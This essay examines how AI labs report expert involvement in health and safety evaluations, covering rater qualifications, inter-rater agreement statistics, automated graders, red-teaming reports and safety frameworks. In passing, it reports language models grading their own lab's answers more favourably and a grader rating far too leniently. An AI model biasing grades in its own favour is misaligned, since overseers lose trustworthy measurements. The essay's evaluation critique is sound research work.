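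Google's claims about mental health credit its own clinical teams, not these contractors, so none of this refutes them. But the GlobalLogic pool did include people with PhDs in physics, so Google could have truthfully said that physicists rated Gemini's answers even though a non-physicist was rating answers about physics. An outsider should ask what share of the responses in a field went to people qualified in it, and whether raters could decline responses outside their expertise. If ratings from this pool don't directly affect the models, as Google says in its defense, then neither do the ratings of any doctors in it.

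### Recruitment, pay and contracts

PhysicianBench found its clinicians through professional networks at Stanford. AI labs also hire through data vendors, companies that recruit people to write and rate training data. Mercor, one of the best known, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026).

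Mercor's job listing *Medical Expert* offered US physicians with at least two years of practice $130 to $180 an hour to work for "a leading AI lab". The job board Mozibox carried what appears to be the same listing, open to psychiatrists among others, for at least 20 hours a week over six weeks. That comes to at least 120 hours and $15,600 per physician. The work was on medical research tasks and workflows, not on safety. Applicants had to send a résumé, fill out a form and do a 25-minute interview. Someone may have checked their licenses later. Outsiders could ask who did, because a lab and its vendor could each assume that the other had.

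Pay is a rough check on credentials. GlobalLogic's raters told Bansal that wages started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for the more specialized "super raters". Few practicing psychiatrists would work for $21 an hour, although some might advise a lab for free. How a company pays also affects the work. The Chinese doctor who labeled records earned more for doing more. Some of his colleagues worked through the night to make four or five times the base salary, and their total output would have looked impressive.

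Even well-qualified people may have little room to use their judgment. A second doctor in the same article, who evaluated models for two months, said the company discouraged raters from giving full marks and had them look for faults so that the model would seem to improve gradually. The third, a dermatologist, was told to stick to common diseases and avoid disputes over rare ones. These accounts come from three people who quit, and other companies may behave better. A lab can rule out such restrictions by publishing its instructions to raters.

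Confidentiality makes all of these accounts hard to collect. 凤凰网 describes a writer who had to install monitoring software to work for Mercor. Her managers referred to the company whose AI she was training only as "the client". Like most of the workers in the article, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation. Physicians may get better terms, but a psychiatrist hired this way might be unable to confirm that she had worked on a particular lab's model, even if she wanted to. A reporter who finds nobody willing to talk has therefore learned very little.

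The same writer's project was suspended two days after she began and canceled soon afterward. Mercor also warns doctors in its *Physician* listing that a project may end early. A lab that counts everyone who joined a project will include people who barely started.

Paying experts is normal, and probably better than relying on whoever will work for free. But an expert who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the lab, and shares or research funding from the lab create a stronger tie than an hourly fee. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, every physician involved in annotation, review or adjudication declared any conflicts of interest concerning the models under evaluation and related products. Anyone with a direct conflict stayed out of the final decision on the criterion concerned. A lab can't exclude everyone it pays, but it could publish similar declarations.

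### One pool or several?

OpenAI has described its experts in several ways:

| Date | Description |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 262 physicians, 60 countries, 49 languages, 26 specialties |
| October 2025 | "nearly 300 physicians and psychologists", 60 countries |
| January 2026 | "more than 260 physicians", 60 countries, "dozens of specialties" |
| June 2026 | "more than 260 physicians", 60 countries, 49 languages, 26 specialties |
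| July 2026 | "hundreds of physicians around the world" |

The October entry describes what OpenAI calls its Global Physician Network, and the July wording comes from OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The simplest explanation is that these are all one network, made up of the 262 HealthBench physicians and a few dozen psychologists. But if only "many" of the HealthBench physicians worked on ChatGPT Health, the later group must include some new people or be counted differently. The June 2026 figures for countries, languages and specialties also match those for May 2025. A group whose membership had changed over thirteen months would be unlikely to match on all three, so OpenAI may have reused an old description.

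The answer matters for the claim about 170 mental health experts, who were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. If the network consisted of the 262 physicians and at most 38 psychologists, then at least 132 of the 170 were psychiatrists or primary care practitioners. The 26 specialties would average about ten physicians each. If psychiatry had three times that many, about 100 of the 170 would have been primary care practitioners. This is guesswork, and the true number could be much lower. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many of each profession took part.

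### How much work they did

Dividing a published total by the number of experts gives a first estimate of how much each one did. OpenAI's three sets of clinician ratings from October 2025 add up to 1,814 responses. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that its physicians had given feedback more than 600,000 times over two years, and by June the company reported that they had reviewed more than 700,000 responses. For HealthBench, the grading data that OpenAI made public is a better source, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes it.

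| Published total | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,814 mental health responses | 170 | 11 |
| Feedback given 600,000 times | 260 | 2,300 |
| 700,000 responses | 260 | 2,700 |
| 5,000 HealthBench conversations | 262 | 19 |
| 60,896 HealthBench gradings | 186 | 327 |

If a response takes five minutes to review, 11 responses take less than an hour and 2,700 take about 225 hours. But these averages aren't enough to show that the mental health experts did almost nothing or that the physicians did a great deal.

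Only psychiatrists and psychologists among the 170 experts took part in this review. If there were 20 of them and each response had one reviewer, they averaged 91 responses each. But some responses must have had more than one reviewer, because OpenAI reported how often the experts agreed. If every response had two, each of the 20 would have done about 181 reviews, or 15 hours' work. The 1,814 responses don't include whatever the other 150 experts did.

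The first problem with the larger totals is that they count different things. In January OpenAI counted the times physicians gave feedback. By late April, when Optometry Times (2026) reported the figure of 700,000, the company was counting responses. Such counts can be far apart. In the HealthBench data, 186 physicians made 60,896 gradings of 29,511 items, where an item is one response judged on one criterion, and most items had two graders. Dividing items by physicians gives 159 each, about half the true average of 327 gradings. A count can also overstate the work, since a physician who judges a single response on ten criteria could be said to have given feedback ten times.

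An average also doesn't show how unevenly the work was divided. If a tenth of the 260 physicians did 80 percent of the 700,000 reviews, those 26 people would have done about 21,500 each, roughly a year of full-time work, and everyone else about 600. The model would then mostly reflect the judgment of 26 doctors, even if the other 234 came from many countries. OpenAI could show whether this happened by publishing the median number of reviews per physician and the share done by the busiest tenth. It has already released similar data for HealthBench, where each grader has an anonymous ID and anyone can count that person's gradings.

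OpenAI also wrote in June that a physician reviews a new response "every few minutes". One review every three minutes, day and night, would be about 175,000 a year. Split among 260 people, that is 13 each per week, or about an hour's work.

Hours are a better measure of experts' work than the number of items, because some items take much more work than others. The Chinese labeler needed two or three minutes to attach 10 to 20 labels to a new patient's record, or about ten seconds per label. Hisada and colleagues had a specialist revise about 13 criteria for a single consultation, and two other physicians independently reviewed the result.

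The Japanese team also published logs of what its eight physicians changed. A language model had drafted the adapted criteria. The specialists accepted its version for 80.7 percent of them, kept the plain translation for most of the rest, and rewrote only 4.4 percent from scratch. The high acceptance rate could mean that the drafts were good or that tired doctors approved too much, but independent reviewers raised no issue with 93.6 percent of the resulting criteria. The seven board-certified specialists came from cardiology, gastroenterology, obstetrics and gynecology, and neurology. None was a psychiatrist, although one of the changes replaced American helplines with a Japanese mental health service. Describing the project only as "developed with eight physicians" would have been accurate but would have left out both the physicians' specialties and how much they changed.

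### Naming people who don't want to be named

Labs have good reasons not to publish a full list of raters. Clinicians who review conversations about suicide or child abuse may not want strangers contacting them about this work, and their employers may not know they do it. Raters who expect to be named may also be less willing to criticize a model. Labs can name contributors who consent, as in HealthBench, but they shouldn't make consent a condition of the job.

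The objection is much weaker against publishing totals. Outsiders could answer most questions about the experts' competence and how much work they did from a table of specialties, roles, countries, languages and hours, and nobody would be identified provided the groups were large enough. Replacing names with codes doesn't always protect people. PhysicianBench lists one psychiatrist, who has five years' experience and was recruited through Stanford's networks, and a colleague could probably guess who it is. A lab with 170 clinicians could avoid this by giving experience in ranges and combining small specialties.

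Totals can't prove that the people exist or that their licenses are real. To allow a check, a lab could give the full list in confidence to an auditor, who could check a random sample. If a tenth of the credentials on a list of 170 were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false one about 97 percent of the time.

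## Judging what the experts' ratings show

How often qualified raters agree limits what anyone can conclude from their ratings, however many they produce. If one psychiatrist calls a reply to a suicidal user safe and another calls it dangerous, a lab can't train its model toward both opinions. In the October 2025 review, clinicians counted 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses. OpenAI reported that these clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, and it called this reliability "fair".

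### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of responses that two raters put in the same category. It sounds better than it is, because two people rating at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

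Chance agreement depends on how often the raters use each category. If two clinicians each call half of the responses undesirable, by chance they would both say "undesirable" 25 percent of the time and both say "desirable" another 25 percent, so chance agreement is 50 percent. OpenAI's range then gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they each call only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68 percent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), and the same range gives a kappa of 0.09 to 0.28.

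| Share rated undesirable | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% | Kappa at 77% | Of responses either clinician flagged, share both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 | 55–63% |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 | 35–45% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 16–27% |
| 15% | 75% | −0.14 | 0.10 | 2–13% |

The table assumes that both raters call the same percentage of items undesirable. If one called 30 percent undesirable and the other 10 percent, the kappas in the 20 percent row would be 0.15 and 0.32, so this assumption affects kappa less than the share rated undesirable does.

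OpenAI didn't publish the share, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its clinicians agreed reasonably well or barely more than they would have by chance. The word "fair" doesn't settle it, because one common scale uses it for values from 0.21 to 0.40 and another for values from 0.40 to 0.59.

The agreement figure does, however, set a minimum for GPT-4o's failure rate, which makes the clinicians' result harder to dismiss as chance than it would be if that rate were only 10 percent. When two clinicians disagree about a response, exactly one of them has called it undesirable. If they disagree on at least 23 percent of responses, they must on average call at least 11.5 percent undesirable. GPT-4o did worse than the new model, so its rate must have been higher, at least about 14 percent if each model supplied half of the responses and the agreement figure covers those same responses.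 At that rate, luck alone would produce a reduction as large as 39 percent only about one time in forty.

When bad responses are rare, a few disagreements can pull kappa close to zero even if the raters are careful. A lab can avoid arguments about which statistic to use by publishing four counts: the responses both raters called desirable, those both called undesirable, and those in each of the two ways the raters could split. It should also say how many responses had a second rater. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), clinicians rated 375 exchanges, but only 104 had the two or more raters needed to measure agreement.

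### How far clinicians agree about chatbots

Recent studies that report more detail have reached very different results. The most pessimistic are in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practicing with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Each then rated the same 360 responses on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm, without knowing which of four models had written them. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, and the researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD.

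Like kappa, the intraclass correlation can be misleadingly low. If nearly all the responses are about equally good, small differences between raters account for most of the variation in scores. The average deviation in this study was only about half a point on a five-point scale. The paper is also inconsistent about its two harm scales. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results, high scores on these scales mean more harm. If the methods section is right, the psychiatrist reported as seeing the most potential harm actually saw the least.

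Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, got much better agreement with a more structured procedure. They trained six licensed clinicians to use a 30-item form and had three of them rate each of 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and an artificial user. The form produced one of four ratings, including "best practice" and "high potential for harm", on each of five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their counts imply that any two clinicians agreed 83 percent of the time. With four categories, they would have agreed only about 28 percent of the time by chance, and the agreement corrected for chance, or kappa, is 0.77. OpenAI's best figure, 77 percent, is only six points lower, but with two categories its kappa can't be much above 0.54.

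The same team's clinicians had agreed far less a few months earlier. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 15 licensed clinicians rated 75 simulated conversations after limited training, using answer options that the team later admitted were unclear. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57 percent of the time. The team changed the training, the rubric and the conversations between the two rounds, so it isn't possible to tell how much each change helped. But clinicians don't change their views of suicide care that much in a few months, so a good part of the early disagreement probably came from the instructions.

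Good instructions didn't remove the most serious disagreements. When two clinicians disagreed in the later round, the most common pairing was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

### Telling the causes apart

Two experts may rate a response differently because their clinical judgment differs, or because the lab wrote vague instructions or hired someone unsuited to the task. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists to look for the cause. The psychiatrists agreed least on how well a response made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 92 percent of responses a 2 on this factor, reserving high marks for those that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest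 professional help and not claim to offer therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that more calibration can't resolve a disagreement of principle like this. That may be true of the psychiatrists' beliefs, but one more sentence in the rubric, stating whether a good score requires an explicit reminder, would probably have brought their ratings much closer together. The lab would then have chosen one clinical view over another, and outsiders could ask who made the choice and why. If the lab instead averages the scores, a 2 and a 4 become a 3, which neither psychiatrist would have given.

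OpenAI's HealthBench shows a different pattern. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that physicians split on 22.5 percent of the items they graded and judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time, which implies a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.36. But differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28 percent of items when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13 percent when the medicine itself was uncertain, the same as when nothing was uncertain. Test writers can therefore reduce some disagreement by filling in the missing facts. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained. Some may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but this can't be measured because none of them graded the same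 item twice.

A lab could narrow down the cause with fairly ordinary data:

| Possible cause | What the lab should collect | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent raters | Repeat ratings of the same responses, weeks apart | Raters contradict themselves |
| Vague instructions | Ratings before and after clarifying the rubric | Agreement rises on the clarified criteria |
| Unqualified raters | Ratings broken down by profession and specialty | Specialists agree with each other but not with the rest |
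| Different clinical judgment | Each rater's scores and written reasons | Raters are consistent, but their reasons conflict |

OpenAI published only the range of agreement for its October 2025 ratings. It knows whether each rater was a psychiatrist or a psychologist, so it could break the ratings down by profession without any new work.

### From the expert to the automated grader

An expert's judgment usually reaches an automated grader through a rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two criteria from HealthBench. One gives a response 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and the other deducts 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed dose. The grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, adds up the points and divides by the maximum possible. A response that earns 12 of 20 possible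 points but loses 8 for the warfarin advice would score 20 percent.

An expert who writes a rubric can check whether it captures their judgment. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians compared three to five AI-written medical notes for a case and picked the best and worst before writing criteria. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the automated grader's lowest score for the best note was higher than its highest score for the worst. This test catches rubrics that plainly don't work, but it is easy to pass because the clinicians already knew which notes their criteria had to separate.

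HealthBench's makers checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well the grader matches physicians' "met" and "not met" verdicts, giving both kinds equal weight even if one is much rarer. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) gives GPT-4.1's score as 0.709, close to the physicians' agreement with one another. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the physicians' gradings, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and the physicians 0.681.

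This is good evidence that the grader's scores aren't arbitrary, but it is weaker than it sounds. The physicians agreed with each other only modestly, so matching their level of agreement is not hard. The check also covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share, while HealthBench has 48,562, most of them written for a single conversation. A grader could apply the shared criteria well and still misread a specific one about warfarin.

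A grader can agree with physicians as well as they agree with each other and still give a model the wrong score. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the grader. Its agreement with physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 among the physicians themselves, but it gave one of OpenAI's open models a HealthBench score about 7 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and nearly 12 points higher on the hardest questions. Physicians' disagreements fall partly in both directions, so they tend to cancel out over thousands of gradings, whereas a grader that always errs in the same direction shifts the whole score.

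For safety, the potentially harmful cases a grader misses matter more than its average agreement with clinicians. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tested as graders agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, but they missed 15 to 23 percent of the cases that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm. As a grader, GPT-4o agreed much better with clinicians about its own conversations (0.92) than about those of the newer Gemini 3 (0.71). A lab that validates a grader on an older model should therefore check it again on the new one. An earlier version of the team's grader was far too lenient, rating 88 percent of chatbot behavior as best practice when clinicians gave that rating only 46 percent of the time.

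Breaking a broad judgment into small yes-or-no questions makes a grader easier to trust. In *RubricsTree* (2026), this raised agreement (kappa) between the grader and six experts from 0.43 to 0.79. But the yes-or-no questions may not capture the expert's overall impression. A psychiatrist can notice that a reply asks the right safety question far too late, or lists six resources for someone who can barely read one. If none of the yes-or-no questions covers the problem, the grader has no basis for deducting points.

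Developers may also drop criteria from training when experts disagree about them. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trained a therapy chatbot using a standard scale of therapists' skills, dropped two skills because expert raters didn't agree enough about them. One was applying techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. Dropping them made the training signal more reliable, but the chatbot got no reward for a skill that most therapists would consider central.

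### When a lab's model grades its own

Labs often use their own models as graders, as OpenAI did when it chose GPT-4.1 for HealthBench. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether this affects the grades. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and collected answers from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A good answer would admit that something was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. All four models then graded all 200 answers.

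OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 14 percent of the time and came second when it graded itself, but failed 30 percent of the time and came third when the other three models graded it. Some of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 graded all the models leniently. After adjusting for this, its advantage from grading itself was about 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 50. Across all four labs, models seemed to favor answers from their own lab (p = 0.04), although 0.04 was the lowest value the test could have produced with only four models.

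Afrasyab also had two independent clinicians rate 50 of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They agreed 74 percent of the time, which is in the middle of OpenAI's range. Afrasyab published how often each clinician approved an answer, so readers can calculate the kappa, which is 0.47. The stricter clinician approved 52 percent of the answers and the more lenient one 70 percent, while the four graders approved between 66 and 84 percent. Using several graders didn't fully solve the problem, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four approved.

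The deletions were crude, and Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 different prompts behind those 50 answers still had enough information to be answered. The exact figures may not hold up in a larger study, but outsiders should still ask which model graded a lab's safety tests, and whether the lab compared that model with a competitor's model and with clinicians.

### GPT-5.5 Instant against physicians

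In June 2026, OpenAI reported that physicians had rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to health questions above answers written by other physicians. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, the model led in all five categories, with its highest score, 89.9 percent, for following instructions. OpenAI described parts of the method but left out much of what a reader would need to judge it:

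| | What OpenAI said | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI | How many, their specialties, any guidance on length or format |
| Conversations | "Representative" health conversations | How many, where they came from, who chose them |
| Panel | Physicians other than the writers | How many, their specialties, whether they had helped write OpenAI's rubrics |
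| Blinding | Nothing | Whether the panel knew, or could guess, who wrote each answer |
| Ratings | 3,500 reviewed responses | How many were by physicians, how many raters each had, how often raters agreed |
| Results | Higher ratings on every criterion and fewer failures | The number of failures, margins of error |

Some of the design favored the physicians, who had unlimited time to answer each question, as few doctors do in practice. A separate panel graded the answers, so nobody graded their own work. The result is also plausible, given how good current models are at this kind of writing.

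Blinding is the most important omission. Hiding the author's name may not be enough, because chatbots tend to write long, neatly organized answers, while a busy doctor might write four plain sentences. Raters who recognize the model's style could favor it or mark it down. Length could affect the ratings even if raters don't recognize the style, since completeness was one of the five criteria. OpenAI could check for both effects by asking raters to guess who wrote each answer, then reporting the results separately for wrong guesses and for answers of similar length.

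The figure of 3,500 is also little help in judging how far the result applies to doctors in general. If 875 of the responses came from physicians, the margin of error on their average score would be only two or three percentage points. But if ten physicians wrote all 875, the comparison would mostly be with those ten people, and a different ten might do noticeably better or worse.

The panel may also have shared OpenAI's idea of a good answer. OpenAI says it turns feedback from its network of physicians into the rubrics it uses to measure its models. If the panelists came from that network, they may have rewarded the qualities they had already taught OpenAI to look for. High ratings would still show that the model meets those physicians' standard, but patients or outside doctors might have a different one.

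OpenAI's earlier models had also outscored doctors' written answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported in May 2025 that answers written by unaided doctors scored lowest in OpenAI's tests of September 2024 models. OpenAI acknowledged then that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so the task may suit a model better than a physician. The June 2026 panel also compared GPT-5.5 Instant with older models, which is a fairer test of progress because all of them were built to write such answers.

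## Reading reports of expert red-teaming

Specialists who red-team a model search for worse responses than those a lab might show to clinicians for rating. But labs use "red-teaming" for several kinds of work, and similar work can go by different names. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had experts try out biology scenarios of their own and score how much the model helped. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this "probing" and distinguishes it from red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. Anthropic put what seems to be similar work under the heading "Expert red teaming" in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It is safer to check what the experts did than to rely on the label.

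In open-ended probing, experts choose what to try and adjust as they go. A psychiatrist might discover that a model responds well to a direct statement about suicide but misses the danger in a long, friendly conversation. Probing can find failures that nobody expected, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate because each expert tries different things.

A structured evaluation, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, gives every model the same set of questions or tasks. The lab can compare scores across models, but the test can reveal only the kinds of failure its writers thought of.

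In a methods review, experts check whether the lab's own tests support its conclusions, and they may never use the model. OpenAI arranged a review like this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few others could afford to repeat that work, so the company asked outside experts to criticize its method and results.

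A good report on any of these activities answers nine questions:

1. Who took part, and what were their qualifications?
2. How many hours did each person spend?
3. Which version of the model did they test, and with which safeguards?
4. What else could they see, such as the model's written reasoning or the lab's earlier results?
5. What did the lab ask them to do?
6. What failures did they find, and in how many attempts?
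7. What did the lab fix?
8. Did anyone repeat the failing attempts after the fix?
9. Who decided what the public could read?

When experts probe a model, readers need to know how many hours they spent and what instructions they had, since an expert with one afternoon will mostly find the obvious problems. For a fixed test, readers need the exact number of attempts and failures. For a methods review, they need the list of recommendations and the lab's response to each. The STREAM standard for reporting evaluations covers some of these details. A lab can report all of this without publishing dangerous prompts, because it can describe a failure in general terms and say whether the problem was fixed.

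The safeguards in question 3 are easy to overlook. Testing a model without them shows what it can do, while testing the finished product shows what a user could get from it. A good result on the product is weak evidence about the underlying model, which matters if someone later finds a way around the safeguards.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts to get a bad response and never gets one. If the model's true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The team can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. For n attempts without a failure:

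upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works well once n is above about 30.

| Independent attempts, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A failure rate of 1 percent would still mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations of the kind tested. Even quite large tests can miss rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would complete a 520-prompt test without failing 59 percent of the time.

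The bound applies only to attempts of the same kind as those tested. Results from three hundred single messages in English can't establish how a model behaves in long conversations or in Portuguese. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If an automated grader misses a fifth of them, as some did in the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, the 1 percent bound becomes about 1.25 percent.

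The assumption that expert red-teaming most often breaks is that attempts are independent. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial in Kaur's terms. If ten psychiatrists send 30 messages each and find no failures, they have run ten trials, and the chance that another such psychiatrist would find a failure could be as high as 26 percent. A lab might instead count 300 attempts and claim a bound of 1 percent, which would describe the chance of failure per message. Fixed tests have a milder version of the same problem, because their writers often produce many variants of one prompt. With 30 prompts in ten variants each and a modest correlation of 0.1 between variants, Kaur's rough correction reduces 300 attempts to about 158 and nearly doubles the bound.

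It can even be unclear what was counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out how often an individual response was harmful, which is what matters to a user. In a preliminary look at nine such documents from major labs, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of attempts.

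A clean result also means little unless the team could have found a problem. Kaur recommends testing the team on a positive control, a model already known to have the fault, to measure how often they detect it. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks unsafe models 90 percent of the time and acceptable ones 10 percent of the time. One clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, so a reader who thought it 50 percent likely to be acceptable would now think it 90 percent likely. If the team also breaks acceptable models 85 percent of the time, a clean campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Almost no lab publishes its actual rates.

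Mental health is a good field for such controls, because labs have older models that they know are worse. OpenAI could have clinicians red-team its current model and the GPT-5 of August 2025, which failed 73 percent of the company's hard mental health cases, without telling them which was which. If the clinicians found no failures in the August model either, finding none in the current one would be very weak evidence that it is safe.

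A single failure needs the same care. If a team reproduces a harmful response, it has shown that the model can produce one, even if every other attempt got a safe response. But one failure in 520 attempts can still be fairly good news about the failure rate. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would fail about five times on average in that many attempts, so a single failure suggests that the true rate is lower.

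### Grading OpenAI's account of outside testing

OpenAI's November 2025 post is an overview that refers readers to system cards and outside reports for results. The table's grades apply only to the post. OpenAI uses "independent evaluation" to mean evaluation in which outside organizations choose their own methods, so this column can include both fixed tests and open-ended work.

| Question | Independent evaluation | Expert probing | Methods review |
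|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Names several organizations | "A panel", with no number or credentials | Unnamed assessors |
| Hours | Not stated | Not stated | "Multi-week", no hours |
| Model and safeguards | Early versions, some without safeguards | A version trained to refuse nothing | gpt-oss, fine-tuned for the worst case |
| Other access | Some test results; for some testers, the model's reasoning | Not stated | Records of test runs, details of the fine-tuning |
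| Instructions | Use their own methods | Try their own scenarios and score the help | Recommend improvements |
| Failures | Left to other documents | Left to system cards | Mentions gaps but doesn't list them |
| Fixes | Not stated | Not stated | Changed the fine-tuning process |
| Retest | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication | OpenAI approves | OpenAI approves | OpenAI approves |

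The post describes the experts' access and instructions well, but gives too little detail about who they were and how many hours they worked. Its best feature is its account of the methods review. OpenAI says the gpt-oss paper and system card record which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. Such a record helps outsiders tell whether experts influenced the work or were merely consulted, although here they changed a test and not the model's training.

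OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which few companies would do. The contracts require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its approval to those grounds. The contracts define confidential information to include the output of unreleased models, anything a tester discovers by using them, and the terms of the agreement itself. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research results that come from a publicly released version, so a tester could perhaps reproduce a finding after launch, too late to affect the release. Assessors whom OpenAI has since embedded in the company work under different terms. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers and says payment never depends on the results.

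We have a fuller account of fixing and retesting from OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming* reports that by August the institute had filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports that led to fixes, including engineering changes and further training of the classifiers that screen conversations. The testers could use unreleased safeguards and versions of the model with some protections removed. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings and repeated rounds of probing, strengthening and retesting. Both pages summarize OpenAI's own account, but that account is much more convincing than a count of experts, because it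 links outsiders' work to specific fixes. Most of the reported fixes were to the safeguards around the model.

### Grading Anthropic's biology experts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relies on biology and chemistry experts for one of its most important judgments. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon (a level it calls CB-1), but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). Anthropic holds this judgment "with some uncertainty".

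The card does well on question 3. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic notes which one it used in each evaluation. Unless it says otherwise, Anthropic tests the final version. It also deserves credit for being open about its uncertainty.

It does worse on who took part. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but notes that this conclusion rests mostly on human testing that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. If those three had each run one independent campaign and found nothing, the upper bound in the table above would be 63 percent. Three people finding nothing is weak evidence unless the lab also knows how often they would succeed against a model that had the ability, though the high bound doesn't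 mean the model is probably dangerous.

Measuring that is difficult for CB-2, because Anthropic doesn't think even its strongest model has reached that level. One possible substitute is to have a leading specialist secretly answer in the model's place and see whether the testers notice the difference.

The risk evaluations in the April card appear to have involved more people. *Section 2*, an online summary of those evaluations, reports at least 12 experts and a median rating of 2 out of 4 for how much the model helped. For a catastrophic risk, the highest ratings and the reasons for them are more informative than the median, which could still be 2 even if five of the 12 experts had given the model a 4.

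Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations itself. METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model's ability to automate AI research, but the outside analysis found no disclosed third-party assessment of the biology and chemistry results. According to that analysis, SecureBio had recently reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using non-public information, so such a check is feasible. Without one, readers get the experts' views only as Anthropic presents them.

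If experts find that a model knows too much, the lab's fix is usually to strengthen safeguards or delay the release. Anthropic kept the biology safeguards from the previous Fable model, so an outsider should ask what result from the experts would have changed that decision, and whether Anthropic set that threshold before it saw their scores.

### What labs promise in their safety frameworks

A system card describes past testing, while a safety framework describes how a lab plans to manage catastrophic risks from future models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for the organization SaferAI, scores each of 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. A score of 0 percent means no mention, 25 percent means limited information and 50 percent means a moderately detailed commitment.

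| Commitment | Scores |
|---|---|
| Outsiders vet the lab's methods for testing capabilities | 25% for G42 and Magic, 0–10% for the rest |
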